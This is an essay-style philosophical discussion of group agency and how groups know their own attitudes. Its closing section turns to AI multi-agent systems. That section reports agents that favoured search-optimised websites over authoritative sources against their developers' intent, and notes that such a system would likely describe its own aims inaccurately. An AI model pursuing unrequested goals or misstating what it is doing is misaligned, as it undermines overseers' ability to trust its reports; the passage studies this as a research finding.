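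Moen makes a good case that outsiders sometimes have to look at a group's members, but it is less clear that they always do. The committee in his example votes on everything together, and its members know how the others will vote. The bakery's directors, by contrast, voted on demand in January, when they may have had no idea that somebody would propose a southern plant in September, and so had no reason to misrepresent their opinions. By September that vote was on record, and they had to act on it, revise it or let the bakery contradict itself.

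It also isn't unusual for an agent to believe something because it is convenient. A heavy smoker may persuade himself that the evidence against smoking is weak. We need to know what he wanted to believe to explain his belief, but we don't conclude that he isn't an agent. The comparison with a group is imperfect, since the smoker isn't made up of members who can know the truth and vote against it.

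The party's statement may have effects the two members never intended. Once the party has denied that emissions cause warming, it can't blame power stations for rising temperatures without contradicting itself, and journalists can quote the denial for years. If its officials plan accordingly, Pettit would apparently have to say that the party believes what it said, even though none of its members does.

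## How a group could know its own attitudes

If a journalist asked this party what it believes about global warming, its three members would have to remember how they voted rather than consult their own opinions. Answering seems easier for an individual. If a woman says she believes that it will rain, people normally trust her to know what she believes.

We trust organisations in much the same way. The philosopher Lukas Schwengerer observes in *Self-Knowledge in Joint Acceptance Accounts* (2024) that critics often call a political manifesto insincere or unworkable, but that it would be odd to say a party was sincere and had simply got its own intentions wrong. It is less obvious that groups deserve this trust, since those who decide, speak and act for a group may all be different people.

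Suppose a twenty-member geography department votes fourteen to six to support a policy that staff should take trains instead of short flights. That evening the chair writes to the dean, "The department believes this policy is right." Over the next year the department's three-member budget committee approves every request for a short flight and refuses the requests for train tickets, because trains cost more. It did the same in earlier years. The chair has never looked at the travel claims.

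An interpretivist who looked only at the spending would say that the department doesn't believe the policy is right, and so the chair can't have known that it believed this. Most accounts of group self-knowledge start from how the department reached its view, and they give different answers.

### Weakly privileged knowledge

Philosophers call self-knowledge *privileged* if someone's beliefs about her own attitudes are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. This would explain why others normally defer to what she says about herself. How far they should defer depends on what she is reporting. Almost nothing could justify rejecting her sincere claim to be in pain, but strong evidence can justify rejecting her claim to believe something.

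In *Transparent Self-Knowledge for Groups*, Schwengerer describes a group's knowledge of its attitudes as *weakly* privileged. A group is usually better placed than outsiders to say what it believes, but it can be wrong, and outsiders with enough evidence can reasonably contradict it. He suggests that it may take less to overrule a group than to overrule an individual.

A group should also normally be able to answer when someone asks what it thinks. It would be strange for a department to say it had no idea whether it supported a policy, opposed it or was undecided. But this holds only if the question has reached the right people, they are all available and they have had time to confer. It would not be strange for a new lecturer who answers the phone to say "I don't know what we think."

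Groups can answer the question "How do you know?" differently from individuals. The woman who believes that it will rain might only be able to say "I just do" when asked how she knows that she believes it. But if someone asks a department how it knows that it intends to hire Maggie, it can sensibly reply that it discussed the applicants and took a vote. So if a group's self-knowledge is special, that can't be because it needs no evidence.

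### Answering a question about the world

Schwengerer's first account extends Evans's point about how people answer questions about their beliefs. In Evans's example, someone who is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war considers just what he would consider if the question were whether there will be one. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because the thinker looks through the question about his mind to a question about the world. For the geography department it would go like this:

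1. Someone asks whether the department believes that the policy is right.
2. The department uses its normal procedure for settling whether the policy *is* right. It discusses the policy and votes, or recalls the result if it has already done so.
3. If it concludes that the policy is right, it says that it believes so.

The members have to use the department's procedure and not just their own judgement. If the political party's members had relied only on their own judgement, they would have been wrong about what their party believed.

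Philosophers disagree about how one gets from the second step to the third. Schwengerer doesn't commit himself, but he thinks Alex Byrne's rule, "if p, believe that you believe that p", suits groups particularly well. To follow the rule, one has to recognise that p is true, and anyone who recognises this believes it, so the resulting belief about oneself is true. It would normally be true even if p were false, because a department that wrongly concluded that the policy was right would still believe that it was.

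To follow this rule, a group only needs the ability to reach conclusions about the world and draw inferences. Some philosophers think that individuals detect their own attitudes with a kind of inner sense, and they look for evidence of it in child development and the brain. We don't know where to look for such a sense in a group like a geography department. This is a good reason to prefer transparency to an inner sense, but, as Schwengerer acknowledges, it equally favours the view that groups infer their attitudes from evidence about themselves.

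On the transparency account, if a vote is enough to give the department a belief, the department believes that the policy is right and the chair knew this. Byrne's rule can't establish that a vote is enough. Following the rule keeps a department from misdescribing a belief it has, but if the vote was an empty gesture, there was no belief to describe. The rule also directs members' attention away from the evidence that would reveal an empty vote. If the dean repeated his question in June, they would think about emissions and journey times rather than the year's travel claims, and would probably give the same answer.

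### Accepting something twice

Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela, think that a group believes something when its members *jointly accept* it. Roughly, each member openly shows that she is willing to accept the claim together with the others, and they all know this about one another. The members needn't believe the claim privately. Tuomela adds that only the *operative* members, those with a say in the matter, need to jointly accept the claim. At Apple these would include the chief executive but not a shop assistant.

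Schwengerer's account of self-knowledge for such groups has three conditions. A group knows that it has an attitude if and only if:

1. the operative members jointly accept that the group has the attitude;
2. they do so because they believe that they have jointly accepted the attitude itself;
3. the group does have the attitude.

So the group has to accept first that the policy is right and then that the department believes it is right. The second condition rules out lucky guesses. If the members declared the department's support only because the dean was offering money to green departments, they wouldn't thereby know what it believed, even if it happened to support the policy.

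A joint acceptance theorist can say that the members had all agreed to let majority votes settle the department's view. In that case, the department believes that the policy is right, despite the six votes against it and whatever the budget committee does. The chair was at the meeting, so she knew this when she wrote to the dean. But if the members first accepted the sentence "the department believes this policy is right" when they approved the minutes a month later, the department itself did not know what it believed until then. Schwengerer accepts the odd-sounding consequence that a group can lack self-knowledge while its members know what it believes.

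He also argues that the members could hardly all be mistaken about having accepted something. If they all believed that they had accepted it, they would act as though it were true, and so the group would believe it after all. The budget committee casts doubt on this argument. Its three members may remember the vote and still approve the flights, because they see their job as saving money. And if acting on a claim shows that a group believes it, failing to act on it for a year should be evidence that the group doesn't. Schwengerer could answer that the department believes the policy is right and fails to live up to its belief, but then he can't rely on how groups act to show that their members are never all mistaken.

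### Inferring what the group will think

The chair could instead have looked for evidence about her department. In *Collective Vice and Collective Self-Knowledge*, Schwengerer describes how a group might discover that it is closed-minded or gullible. Its members prompt one another and treat the resulting interactions as evidence about the group. The same method could also reveal attitudes. Microsoft, for example, might find out whether it wants to expand by discussing what it would do if various competitors came up for sale.

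Schwengerer later criticised this method as too slow to explain why people ordinarily trust what groups say about themselves, since groups make most such statements without this kind of discussion. But the method would still have helped the chair. If she had asked the budget committee what it would do about a €90 flight when the train cost €240, she would have had a warning before she wrote to the dean.

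Schwengerer (2025), in *Inferential collective self-knowledge*, proposes a different inference, from the process by which a group forms its attitudes to the attitude that the process will produce. Inferential accounts of individual self-knowledge usually start instead from what someone has done or felt, and infer the attitude that explains it. For example, if the chair knows that her department adopts whatever a majority supports, and has heard fourteen colleagues speak in favour of the policy, she can infer what the department will believe before anyone counts the votes. An outsider could draw the same inference, but a group has easier access to its own process, which Schwengerer thinks gives it a minimal form of privilege. He intends the account to fit as many theories of group attitudes as possible.

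So whether the chair knew what her department believed depends on what counts as part of its process for forming beliefs. If the department forms its beliefs by voting alone, she inferred correctly and knew that it believed the policy was right. If a vote becomes the department's belief only once the budget committee starts to act on it, she left out part of the process. Her inference was still reasonable, but the department didn't have the belief, so she didn't know what it thought.

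### Groups whose members don't know

In all these versions of the case, the chair at least knows how the department voted. In a 2022 paper, Schwengerer argued that a group could know its own intention even if no member knew of it. He imagined a physicist and a mathematician who want to prove a claim, q. The physicist tries to prove another claim, p, and the mathematician tries to prove that p implies q. They write the rest of their paper in advance, including a statement that they intend to study a further question, r, if q is true. An assistant who doesn't understand q will publish the paper if both proofs arrive. Both proofs arrive, but neither researcher knows that the other has succeeded. Schwengerer thought readers would rightly treat the published statement as authoritative, so the group seemed to know that it intended to study r.

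Jared Peterson (2022), in *Groups that Fly Blind*, replies that readers would trust the statement only because they assumed the researchers had talked to each other. If a reader rang the physicist to ask about the group's plans for r, she would have to say she had no idea whether they were going ahead. Neither researcher is making plans based on the supposed intention. Peterson argues that anyone who knows her own attitude can examine and change it, which this group cannot do. He thinks the group has not even formed the intention yet.

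Joint acceptance won't provide a better example, because people who have jointly accepted something know that they have done so. Peterson also considers the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that a scientific community can know a result that all its members have forgotten, if anyone who needs it can find it in a journal. Peterson denies that a group could know its own mind in this way, even if Bird is right about knowledge of the world, because a group couldn't reflect on a belief that nobody was aware of.

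Peterson concludes that if groups have minds distinct from their members', they "fly blind". This follows only if what the members know about the group doesn't count as the group's own knowledge. He thinks it shouldn't count, because a separate agent ought to know its own mind for itself. But we wouldn't say a ship was sailing blind if the lookout could see the rocks and was shouting to the helmsman. Schwengerer now accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a group can't know its attitudes unless its members do, and adds only that the group must also jointly accept that it has them. Pettit can accept this too, since he already thinks groups reason through their members.

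Everyone in the geography department knew about the vote, so Peterson's argument doesn't undermine the chair's claim to know the department's official view. The argument matters more if the spending shows that the department really thinks saving money is more important than avoiding flights. The committee considered each request separately and never added them up, so every member may have missed this attitude. On Peterson's view, the department then didn't know about it either.

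Peterson thinks such ignorance makes a group less responsible for what it does, much as we judge a man who fawns on his boss less harshly if he doesn't realise why he does it. But someone in the department could have added up the travel claims in an afternoon. Schwengerer argues that people can blame a group for not examining itself when it could easily have done so, and that seems fair here.

### Steering an attitude and settling a question

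Pettit would say that the chair had maker's knowledge, which comes from forming an attitude rather than observing it. Townsend doubts that members of a voting group have such direct knowledge. The chair can put the policy on the agenda, argue for it, vote for it and propose a different voting rule. But she is trying to influence the department's attitude from outside, and has to wait for the procedure's result. Her knowledge of that result depends on what she already knew about the department's procedures.

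Townsend grants that this is a good description of belonging to an organisation. But he thinks it misdescribes how a person knows her own mind, so he denies that Pettit can use it to show that organisations make up their minds as people do. If Pettit changed his model to fit people better, groups might no longer satisfy it.

On Pettit's model, as with the bakery's announcements, what the department believed depends on whether its members normally follow its votes. If the budget committee had slipped up just this once, the department would have believed that the policy was right, and the chair would have known it. But the committee had been ignoring the department's views on travel for years, so the vote probably didn't make the department believe this, and the chair didn't know what it believed.

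Moran holds that to settle a question is already to have the belief, and Townsend prefers to extend this view to groups. A group would have to settle the question *together*. Townsend's example is a decision he and his wife face about their child's screen time. They could each form an opinion and then bargain, or they could work out together what evidence matters, what standards to apply to it and what follows. If they conclude in the second way that two hours a week is the limit, they believe this as a couple, and they know that they believe it because they have just settled the question.

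Townsend argues that even a straw vote falls short of this, because the members make up their minds separately and the meeting then decides what the group's view should be by counting votes rather than weighing reasons. This seems to underrate the discussion that follows an inconsistent vote. When the bakery's directors argue about whether their market research was worthless, they are discussing the market and not just what the bakery should say about it. Townsend's alternative is also hard for a large group to achieve, and he admits that he doesn't know how much agreement it requires. With six of its twenty members opposed, the geography department probably hadn't settled anything together, in which case it had no belief about the policy for the chair to know.

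Suppose instead that all twenty members had talked until they were convinced. The chair could then say what the department believed because she had helped to settle it, without checking how its procedures worked. But Townsend says that a person who can't bring her attitude into line with her judgement hasn't really settled the question. By that standard, a year of flights would suggest that the department never made up its mind, however sincerely everyone had agreed. The chair couldn't have learned this from the discussion alone. She would have needed evidence about what her department does after it agrees on something, and Townsend's alternative was meant to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

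The dean can get that evidence too. If the department's spending has followed its earlier votes, he has good reason to take the chair's word for what the department believes. If it hasn't, he would do better to ask the person who pays the department's travel claims.

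## Whether a group needs a voice to have a point of view, and whether a voice is enough

The person who pays the geography department's travel claims could work out from them what the department thinks about flying, without hearing from its chair. If conduct alone can reveal what a group thinks, a group might have a point of view even if nobody had ever spoken for it. It also seems possible for somebody to speak fluently for a group that has no attitudes.

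### Agents that say nothing

When a colony of honeybees outgrows its hive, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and cluster on a branch while scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable hollow comes back and dances, and the angle and length of the dance indicate where the hollow is. At first the scouts dance for several sites, but the dances for the poorer ones gradually stop, and the swarm flies to a single site.

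Pettit calls a colony like this an *organic agent*. His model is an animal's body, whose cells interact so that the whole animal perceives, acts and updates its attitudes. The insects don't need a voice to guide them, because they can play their parts without knowing what the colony is trying to achieve. The scout's dance indicates where a hollow is, but it doesn't state what the swarm wants, and nobody could hold the swarm to it.

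The swarm also has something like a point of view. It can't live in two trees, and the scouts normally resolve their conflict before the swarm leaves the branch, so its "opinions" stay coherent at least in this respect. It is more doubtful that this amounts to reasoning.

Pettit considers a flock of birds in which each bird is automatically disposed to move towards any food it detects and to stay within a certain distance of its neighbours. Together these dispositions let the flock forage in many places. Pettit assumes that people couldn't form a group agent this way, since they regard what they do as their own action. That reason doesn't quite rule it out, because a shopper can justify each of her purchases without knowing what pattern they form with everyone else's. But it would be odd to call the shoppers members of anything, and Pettit is interested in groups that have members.

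Members of a human group have to know what they are supposed to go along with, so on Pettit's account they need a voice to follow. The voice need not address anyone outside the group. A secret smuggling ring can follow its leader's voice and so, as Pettit grants, be an agent without committing itself to anybody. It could also use the same voice to tell a customer what it intends.

### Agents and persons

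Pettit takes from Hobbes's definition of a person the idea that the capacity for commitment makes an agent a person. People who avow and pledge their attitudes give others a picture of themselves to rely on, and have to own up when they fail to match it. Companies do this too. They sign contracts, respect other people's property, sue and get sued. Medieval thinkers already described guilds, monastic orders and towns as persons because of what these groups could do in law.

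Pettit uses "person" here in a *functional* sense, which he separates from the *intrinsic* sense, in which being a person is a moral status. A newborn baby has that status even though it can't make promises. The fact that a company can make them doesn't imply that winding it up is like killing someone.

On this view, a group that isn't conversable can be an agent but not a person in the functional sense. If Townsend is right about recognition by outsiders, a smuggling ring that no outsider has heard of is not yet a person either, however well organised it is.

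### A test that ignores speech

Pettit's test for agency, that a system should keep pursuing its goals as circumstances vary, is rather loose. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that also doesn't mention speech. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They developed the criterion because they worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has, but it applies to any kind of group.

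The analysis begins with single agents, using models that have two layers. *Object variables* record what happens, such as how much flour a bakery orders from each mill. Each object variable has a *mechanism variable* that determines how it comes about, such as the purchasing manager's rule for choosing a mill. Mechanisms can depend on one another. For example, the manager's rule may depend on how the mills set their prices, and their pricing may depend on her rule. A *solution* is a setting of all the mechanisms in which each fits the others. In a game between several players, a solution is an equilibrium.

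Whether a mechanism variable counts as an agent depends on a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score, and on a standard of rationality. The main standard is *best response*. Let c be any way in which all the other mechanisms might be set. The agent's rule s in that context must be one of those that maximise its expected utility:

s ∈ argmax over s′ of E[U | s′, c]

For example, if the manager's goal is to spend as little as possible, her rule must give the lowest expected cost whatever pricing rules the mills adopt.

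A *non-trivial* agent must also have different rules in at least two contexts. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition. It turns the heating on when the house is cold and off when it is warm, but if somebody rewired the boiler to cool the house, the thermostat would still switch it on when the house was cold. Its actions vary with the temperature, but its rule never changes.

To apply this to a group, one builds a second, simpler model in which a single variable stands for what the whole group does. A function τ translates detailed outcomes into outcomes of the simple model, and a function ω translates changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if, for every change y that ω can translate,

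P(τ(V) | y) = P\*(V\* | ω(y))

where V stands for the detailed outcomes and V\* for the simple ones. In other words, one can make the change in the detailed model, see what happens and translate the result, or one can translate the change first and see what happens in the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities. If there are several equilibria, they must lead to the same set of them. A *strong* abstraction also requires that every possible setting of the simple mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

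A group can count as a collective agent if the variable that stands for it in a valid abstraction meets the definition of an agent.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues tried this out on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much pollution, q, to produce, and the total for all five countries is Q. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

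where a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. So citizens gain from some pollution at home, gain less from each further unit, and suffer from the total. The simple model replaces all the citizens of a country with a single agent whose utility is Aq − Bq² − DQ².

The researchers then lowered the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked how well the simple model predicted the new pollution levels. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change.

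| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens state their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level that maximizes their total utility. The simple model is exactly right here in theory, because the citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form, in which A is the sum of the a's, B the sum of the b's and D the sum of the d's. The small error arose because the researchers trained a neural network to estimate A relative to B from examples. Median voting has no such proof, but treating each country as an agent still worked well.

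Treating the country as an agent failed when the country drew one citizen at random for each vote and let her preferences decide. The country then had a single voice with perfectly consistent preferences in each vote, yet treating it as an agent gave worse predictions than ignoring the change. Part of the difficulty was that the network had no information about which citizen would be drawn. But this is also a problem with the country itself, because its next decision depends on somebody else's preferences.

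The simulation is a proof of concept, designed to be simple rather than realistic. Its citizens vote on a single number, so their country can't contradict itself the way the bakery's three directors did when they voted on connected questions.

### Where the criterion runs into trouble

Suppose two sisters must each decide, without talking, whether to go to the pub or the café. Each gets 1 if they meet at the pub, 2 if they meet at the café, and nothing if they miss each other. Wanting the same thing does not make them a single agent. A single agent who chose for both of them would always choose the café. But if each sister expects the other at the pub, neither gains by going to the café alone, so meeting at the pub is an equilibrium. The two-agent model therefore has a solution that the single-agent model lacks, so treating the sisters as one agent fails as an abstraction.

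Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that their verdict depends on the standard of rationality. If each sister assumed that the other would adapt to her choice, both would go to the café and the abstraction would hold. In real life, one of them would probably ring the other. Speech can therefore help turn separate people into a collective agent, even if the criterion for being one doesn't include speech.

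Utility functions cause a different problem. If U is constant, every rule maximises it. Requiring an agent's rule to vary doesn't fully solve this, because a rule that varied for no reason would still maximise a constant U. The paper acknowledges that ascribing a constant utility predicts nothing, and it doesn't claim that its definition captures everything philosophers mean by agency. Its models also describe equilibria and not how agents reach them, which matters for AI systems that keep changing their strategies as they learn.

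Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if every member's rule stays the same however the other mechanisms change, provided that the translation preserves all the information on which the group acts. If a bee's rules are fixed for life, then, the swarm may be no better than the thermostat. One could reply that the model should include natural selection, because bees would have evolved different rules if hollow trees had been dangerous. Pettit's test is easier to pass, since it requires only that behaviour vary suitably, as the bottle-righting robot's does under a fixed program. Whether the swarm is an agent may therefore depend on whether its behaviour or its rules must be flexible.

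### Whether group minds are a figure of speech

Some philosophers would say that even an excellent prediction shows only that it is *useful* to talk as though groups had minds. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, defends this view, and describes three versions of it that Pettit had distinguished:

- Group agents are an *expressive* fiction if talk about them is a figurative way of talking about their members. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin spoke of groups as agents only "for the sake of brevity of discussion", and Anthony Quinton, writing in 1976, thought such talk plainly metaphorical.
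- They are a *pragmatic* fiction if the attitudes really belong to whoever represents the group, as Hobbes thought.
- They are a *theoretical* fiction if they merely simplify a model. A scholar of international relations may write that country A "wants" to cut its defence budget but "believes" that country B won't cut its own, without supposing that either country has a mind.

On the expressive view, a bakery's spokesperson summarises what people at the bakery think. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects all three versions of the claim that group agents are fictions, although he accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants can be metaphorical. His reply relies on the discursive dilemma. The directors' majority views contradicted one another, so a spokesperson who announces the position the board finally constructed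 isn't summarising what most directors think.

This seems a good answer to Austin and Quinton. Moen accepts that a group's position can differ from its members' opinions, but denies that the group therefore controls it. He appeals to Dennett's principle that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand what it does. If individuals control the outcome, we don't need a group mind to explain it. Members can vote insincerely, and whoever sets the agenda can often decide the result before anyone votes.

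The directors' votes illustrate this. Suppose the chair wants the new plant. She can ask the board whether demand will grow, and then whether flour will stay cheap, without asking whether both will happen. The board will say yes twice, and the plant will look like a sound investment. A chair who opposed the plant could ask only whether both will happen, and the board would say no. To explain why the board holds its view, we would need to know what the chair wanted.

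But a position can be real even if we can explain where it came from. A woman may want to be a doctor because her father steered every conversation towards medicine, and she still wants it. Moen would answer that she has a mind of her own for her father to influence, while a board has only its members' minds. Both sides can at least agree that a spokesperson isn't enough to give a group a point of view. If group minds are fictions, nobody can make one real by speaking for it. And if Pettit is right, a spokesperson's words give the group an attitude only when its members are ready to act on them.

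### A press office with nothing behind it

Imagine forty independent bakeries that each pay a small yearly fee to the Northern Bakers' Alliance in return for a badge for the window. The Alliance has no board and holds no meetings. The fees pay for two press officers, who announce that the Alliance wants a lower tax on flour and believes that supermarkets are driving out skilled bakers. The press officers remember what they said last year, answer every follow-up question and never contradict themselves.

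Judged by its statements, the Alliance is more coherent than most companies. But if the government offered to cut the tax in return for bakers taking on more apprentices, nothing in the way the Alliance is organised would determine whether it accepted. The press officers would no doubt answer quickly, but no bakery would take on an apprentice because of what they said. Like the rescuers on the beach, the bakeries have no shared procedure for dealing with a new situation, and they don't even have a shared plan for the present one.

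On Pettit's account, the statements give the Alliance no beliefs or goals, because its members never agreed to act on what the press officers said. On Lackey's account of group assertion, the Alliance may still have asserted that supermarkets are driving out bakers, since the bakeries pay the two officers to speak for it. If so, a group could make assertions without having a point of view.

The statements are coherent because the press officers make sure they are. If there is a group agent here, it is probably the press office, whose goal may be to keep earning its fees. A journalist who studied the statements might correctly detect a point of view behind them but attribute it to the wrong group.

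The Alliance could acquire a point of view without changing its statements. A few bakeries might start to plan their apprenticeships around what the press officers said, and others might join them. They might complain when a statement did not fit with an earlier one, and set up a committee to handle the complaints. One could test how far this had gone by changing a statement and seeing whether the bakeries acted differently.

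### What a voice leaves out

Even a voice that everybody follows can't state all of a group's attitudes. When people expected the bakery to leave Portugal, they credited it with an unvoiced belief that its two statements together meant leaving. If its spokesperson had voiced that belief too, the bakery would have had three statements, and would have needed to recognise that the three together meant leaving. If she had stated that as well, there would have been four, and so on. Lewis Carroll pointed out this regress in 1895. At some stage a reasoner has to draw the conclusion rather than add another statement. Pettit says that a group can draw it because its members share a belief that nobody has voiced.

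Groups also have many ordinary attitudes that they never announce. A board that leaves the company to its routines never announces most of what the company thinks about particular orders and deliveries. Pettit says we have to infer these more specific attitudes from the company's behaviour and the general aims it has stated. Boards also don't announce obvious beliefs, such as the belief that their factory has a roof.

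An interpreter who fills in a group's unstated attitudes may end up doubting the stated ones. Suppose a bakery says that it puts quality before price, but switches to a cheaper flour and later to cheaper butter. The interpreter can reconcile this with the statement by supposing that the board thought the cheaper ingredients were just as good. Then she learns that the bakery's tasters had told the board otherwise both times. She could still accept the statement if she supposed that the board distrusted its tasters. But if the board followed their advice whenever they recommended something cheaper, it is far simpler to conclude that the bakery puts price first.

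She would be wiser to defer to the bakery about a decision it has just announced, particularly if the staff usually carry out the board's decisions. Even when she is right to overrule the bakery, she has shown only that its statement about its priorities is false. Customers can still hold the bakery to what it said, as with the policy on fair wages.

### Rovane on deliberating as one

This interpreter looks for the attitudes that make the best sense of what a group says and does. Rovane (2014) argues in *Group Agency and Individualism* that a point of view depends on a commitment to rational unity. An agent with this commitment aims to do whatever would be best given everything it thinks. It has to remove contradictions among its beliefs, settle its priorities, identify its options and work out what its thoughts together imply. It may often fail, but others can then criticise it by a standard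 it accepts.

Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, doubts that a group can meet this standard by voting, even if its voting procedure prevents contradictions. She imagines a philosophy department that votes on complete sets of doctoral requirements. Each set is coherent, but people vote for the same set for different reasons. If the students ask why these courses and exams are required, the director of graduate studies can only report that most of the staff voted for them, for various reasons, because the department has no reasons of its own for its position, clear as that position is.

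She thinks a department should pool its members' considerations and work out together what follows from them. When her own department reviewed its requirements, she favoured having none except the dissertation, but the department also had to consider her colleagues' proposals. It seemed good for students to read philosophy in other languages, but pointless to require a language at a low standard, and a high standard would take time away from philosophy. She could help weigh all this even though she would have set the question aside if the choice had been hers.

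Rovane concludes from this that the thinking she does on the department's behalf is literally not hers, because it belongs to the department's point of view. People who take part in group agents therefore become "rationally fragmented", with points of view smaller than a whole human life. Pettit says only that members put their own attitudes aside while they act for a group. His description seems more natural, since Rovane could at any time decide that the department was behaving badly and stop contributing. She replies that nature doesn't fix where one agent ends and another begins. A girl from a traditional immigrant family who attends an elite high school may deliberate from one point of view at home and another at school, in which case even one person's voice can express two points of view.

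Rovane's account gives speech an important role, mainly speech among a group's own members. One of her examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they meet and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend, so that they could work out together what all their findings meant. On Rovane's view, the project acquired a point of view through these discussions, even though it was secret and announced nothing to the public at the time.

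Rovane also holds that if an agent has a point of view, others can engage it in conversation, argument and criticism. She calls this the social test of personhood. She requires that a group's stated reasons also guide its later decisions. The Alliance doesn't meet this requirement, even though its press officers argue with journalists, because it makes no decisions for those reasons to guide. Her account covers only agents that deliberate, so it doesn't apply to the bees. It may not apply to many large companies either, since she doesn't offer it as a realistic model for very large groups. She says that the further a group is from the model, the less reason we have to think that the group is an agent in its own right.

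### Tollefsen on making sense of groups

Deborah Tollefsen's 2015 book *Groups as Agents*, which Pettit describes as broadly congenial to his own approach, extends interpretivism to organisations. On her view, a group doesn't have to deliberate in the way Rovane recommends, as long as treating it as a rational agent regularly makes sense of what it does.

An interpretivist can treat speech as one more kind of behaviour to interpret. The chair's letter to the dean and the geography department's travel claims are both evidence of what the department thinks about flying. An interpreter who read only the Alliance's press releases would be misled, but she could correct her mistake by looking at what the forty bakeries did.

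Speech is still unusually informative. Someone who watched the northern plant run down its stocks might guess that the bakery was going to close it. But she would struggle to tell from the stocks alone that the bakery meant to close the plant in March because demand was falling, or that it would have kept the plant open if the council had cut the rent. A group that talks can have attitudes as detailed as its sentences, provided it also acts on them.

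When the bakery announces that it will close the plant, Tollefsen and Pettit can both say that it intends to do so. An interpretivist might say so because the bakery has usually done what it announced, while Pettit would say that the announcement created the intention, given the staff's readiness to follow it. The two views will seldom disagree about what a group intends if its members reliably follow its voice. But they explain different reactions if the plant is still baking in April. An analyst who had predicted the closure from the bakery's record would have to revise her opinion of the bakery, as would the mill, but the mill would also want compensation for its lorries.

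## Where an AI collective's statements about itself come from

When a mill asked the bakery's flour-buying collective what it was looking for, the reply was "Our goal is to buy the cheapest flour that meets the standard." If a press officer had written this, the mill could have asked how she knew, and she could have pointed to the minutes of a board meeting. The collective has no board, but its agents work by sending one another text, so in principle somebody could trace the sentence back through the system and see what it depended on.

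### From the request to the reply

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real collective in enough detail to do this. Anthropic makes the Claude language models, and its system answers research questions by searching the web. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, handles a question roughly as follows:

1. It reads the user's question along with standing instructions from the developers, known as a system prompt.
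2. It makes a plan and saves it to an external memory. Its *context*, meaning all the text it has in front of it, can hold 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the plan might otherwise be lost when the context overflows.
3. It creates sub-agents, typically three to five at once. Each gets an objective, a format for its results, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
4. The sub-agents search in parallel. Each has its own context, and they can't coordinate with one another.
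5. They send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it needs more research.
6. A separate agent adds citations, and the user receives the finished report.

Suppose the flour-buying collective works the same way but produces orders and letters instead of research reports. The words "our goal" could then enter at almost any stage, and information could be lost at each one.

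| Stage | How "our goal is the cheapest flour" could get in | What could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model has learned from countless business letters that contain "our goal is" | Anything specific to this bakery |
| System prompt | A developer wrote "You are the bakery's purchasing team" | What the developer meant the team to care about |
| Request | The manager typed "Get us the cheapest flour that meets the standard" | What she took for granted, such as keeping the local mill in business |
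| Plan | The orchestrator restated her request as a goal | Any part of the request that it left out |
| Instructions | The orchestrator gave each sub-agent a version of the goal | The rest of the plan |
| Summaries | A sub-agent wrote "we ranked the mills by price" | How it really ranked them |
| Reply | The agent that answers the mill put everything into the first person plural | Disagreements between the summaries |

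If the sentence came from training or the system prompt, the orchestrator could have written it before any sub-agent had looked at a mill. If it came from the request, it may accurately reflect what the manager wants. Only a sentence that draws on the summaries depends on what the sub-agents did, and only on the parts they reported.

Anthropic's engineers saw information go missing when they initially let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A lead agent that told the user "we are researching the semiconductor shortage" would have been repeating its own instruction. It also couldn't have corrected the sub-agents midway, because it has to wait for each batch to finish.

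Sub-agents also lose details when they condense their findings. Anthropic compares the problem to a game of telephone and suggests that sub-agents save some kinds of work to a file and send the lead agent only a reference to the file. This keeps the details available, but the lead agent still has to open the file to learn them.

Human testers found a third problem, which resembles the flour-buying collective's preference for mills that reply quickly. The early agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. The developers hadn't asked for this, and added advice about source quality to the prompts. If a user had asked the system about its aims, it would probably have said it was looking for reliable information. The testers found the bias by looking at which sources the agents picked.

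### What agents keep to themselves

When only one sub-agent knows a fact, the reply to the mill can reflect it if that sub-agent passes it on. Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to study the same difficulty in people. In these tasks, the members of a group share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. For example, three buyers might all know that Mill A is cheap. One also knows that it delivers late, another that its store is damp, and the third that its best miller has resigned. Each of them would choose Mill A on their own, and they will see that Mill B is better only if they pool what they know.

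People in groups often fail to pool what each of them knows because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups were significantly less likely to find the correct solution when the facts were split between members than when everyone had all of them.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turned this kind of task into HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems for groups of language-model agents. The problems cover subjects such as health care and organisational planning, and five come from experiments on people. Each agent receives the shared information and a private clue, and the agents discuss the problem before deciding. According to *Consilience*, groups built from 15 models in four families persistently failed to combine their clues, even when together they had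 enough information to find the answer. Larger models and better reasoners weren't reliably better at combining clues.

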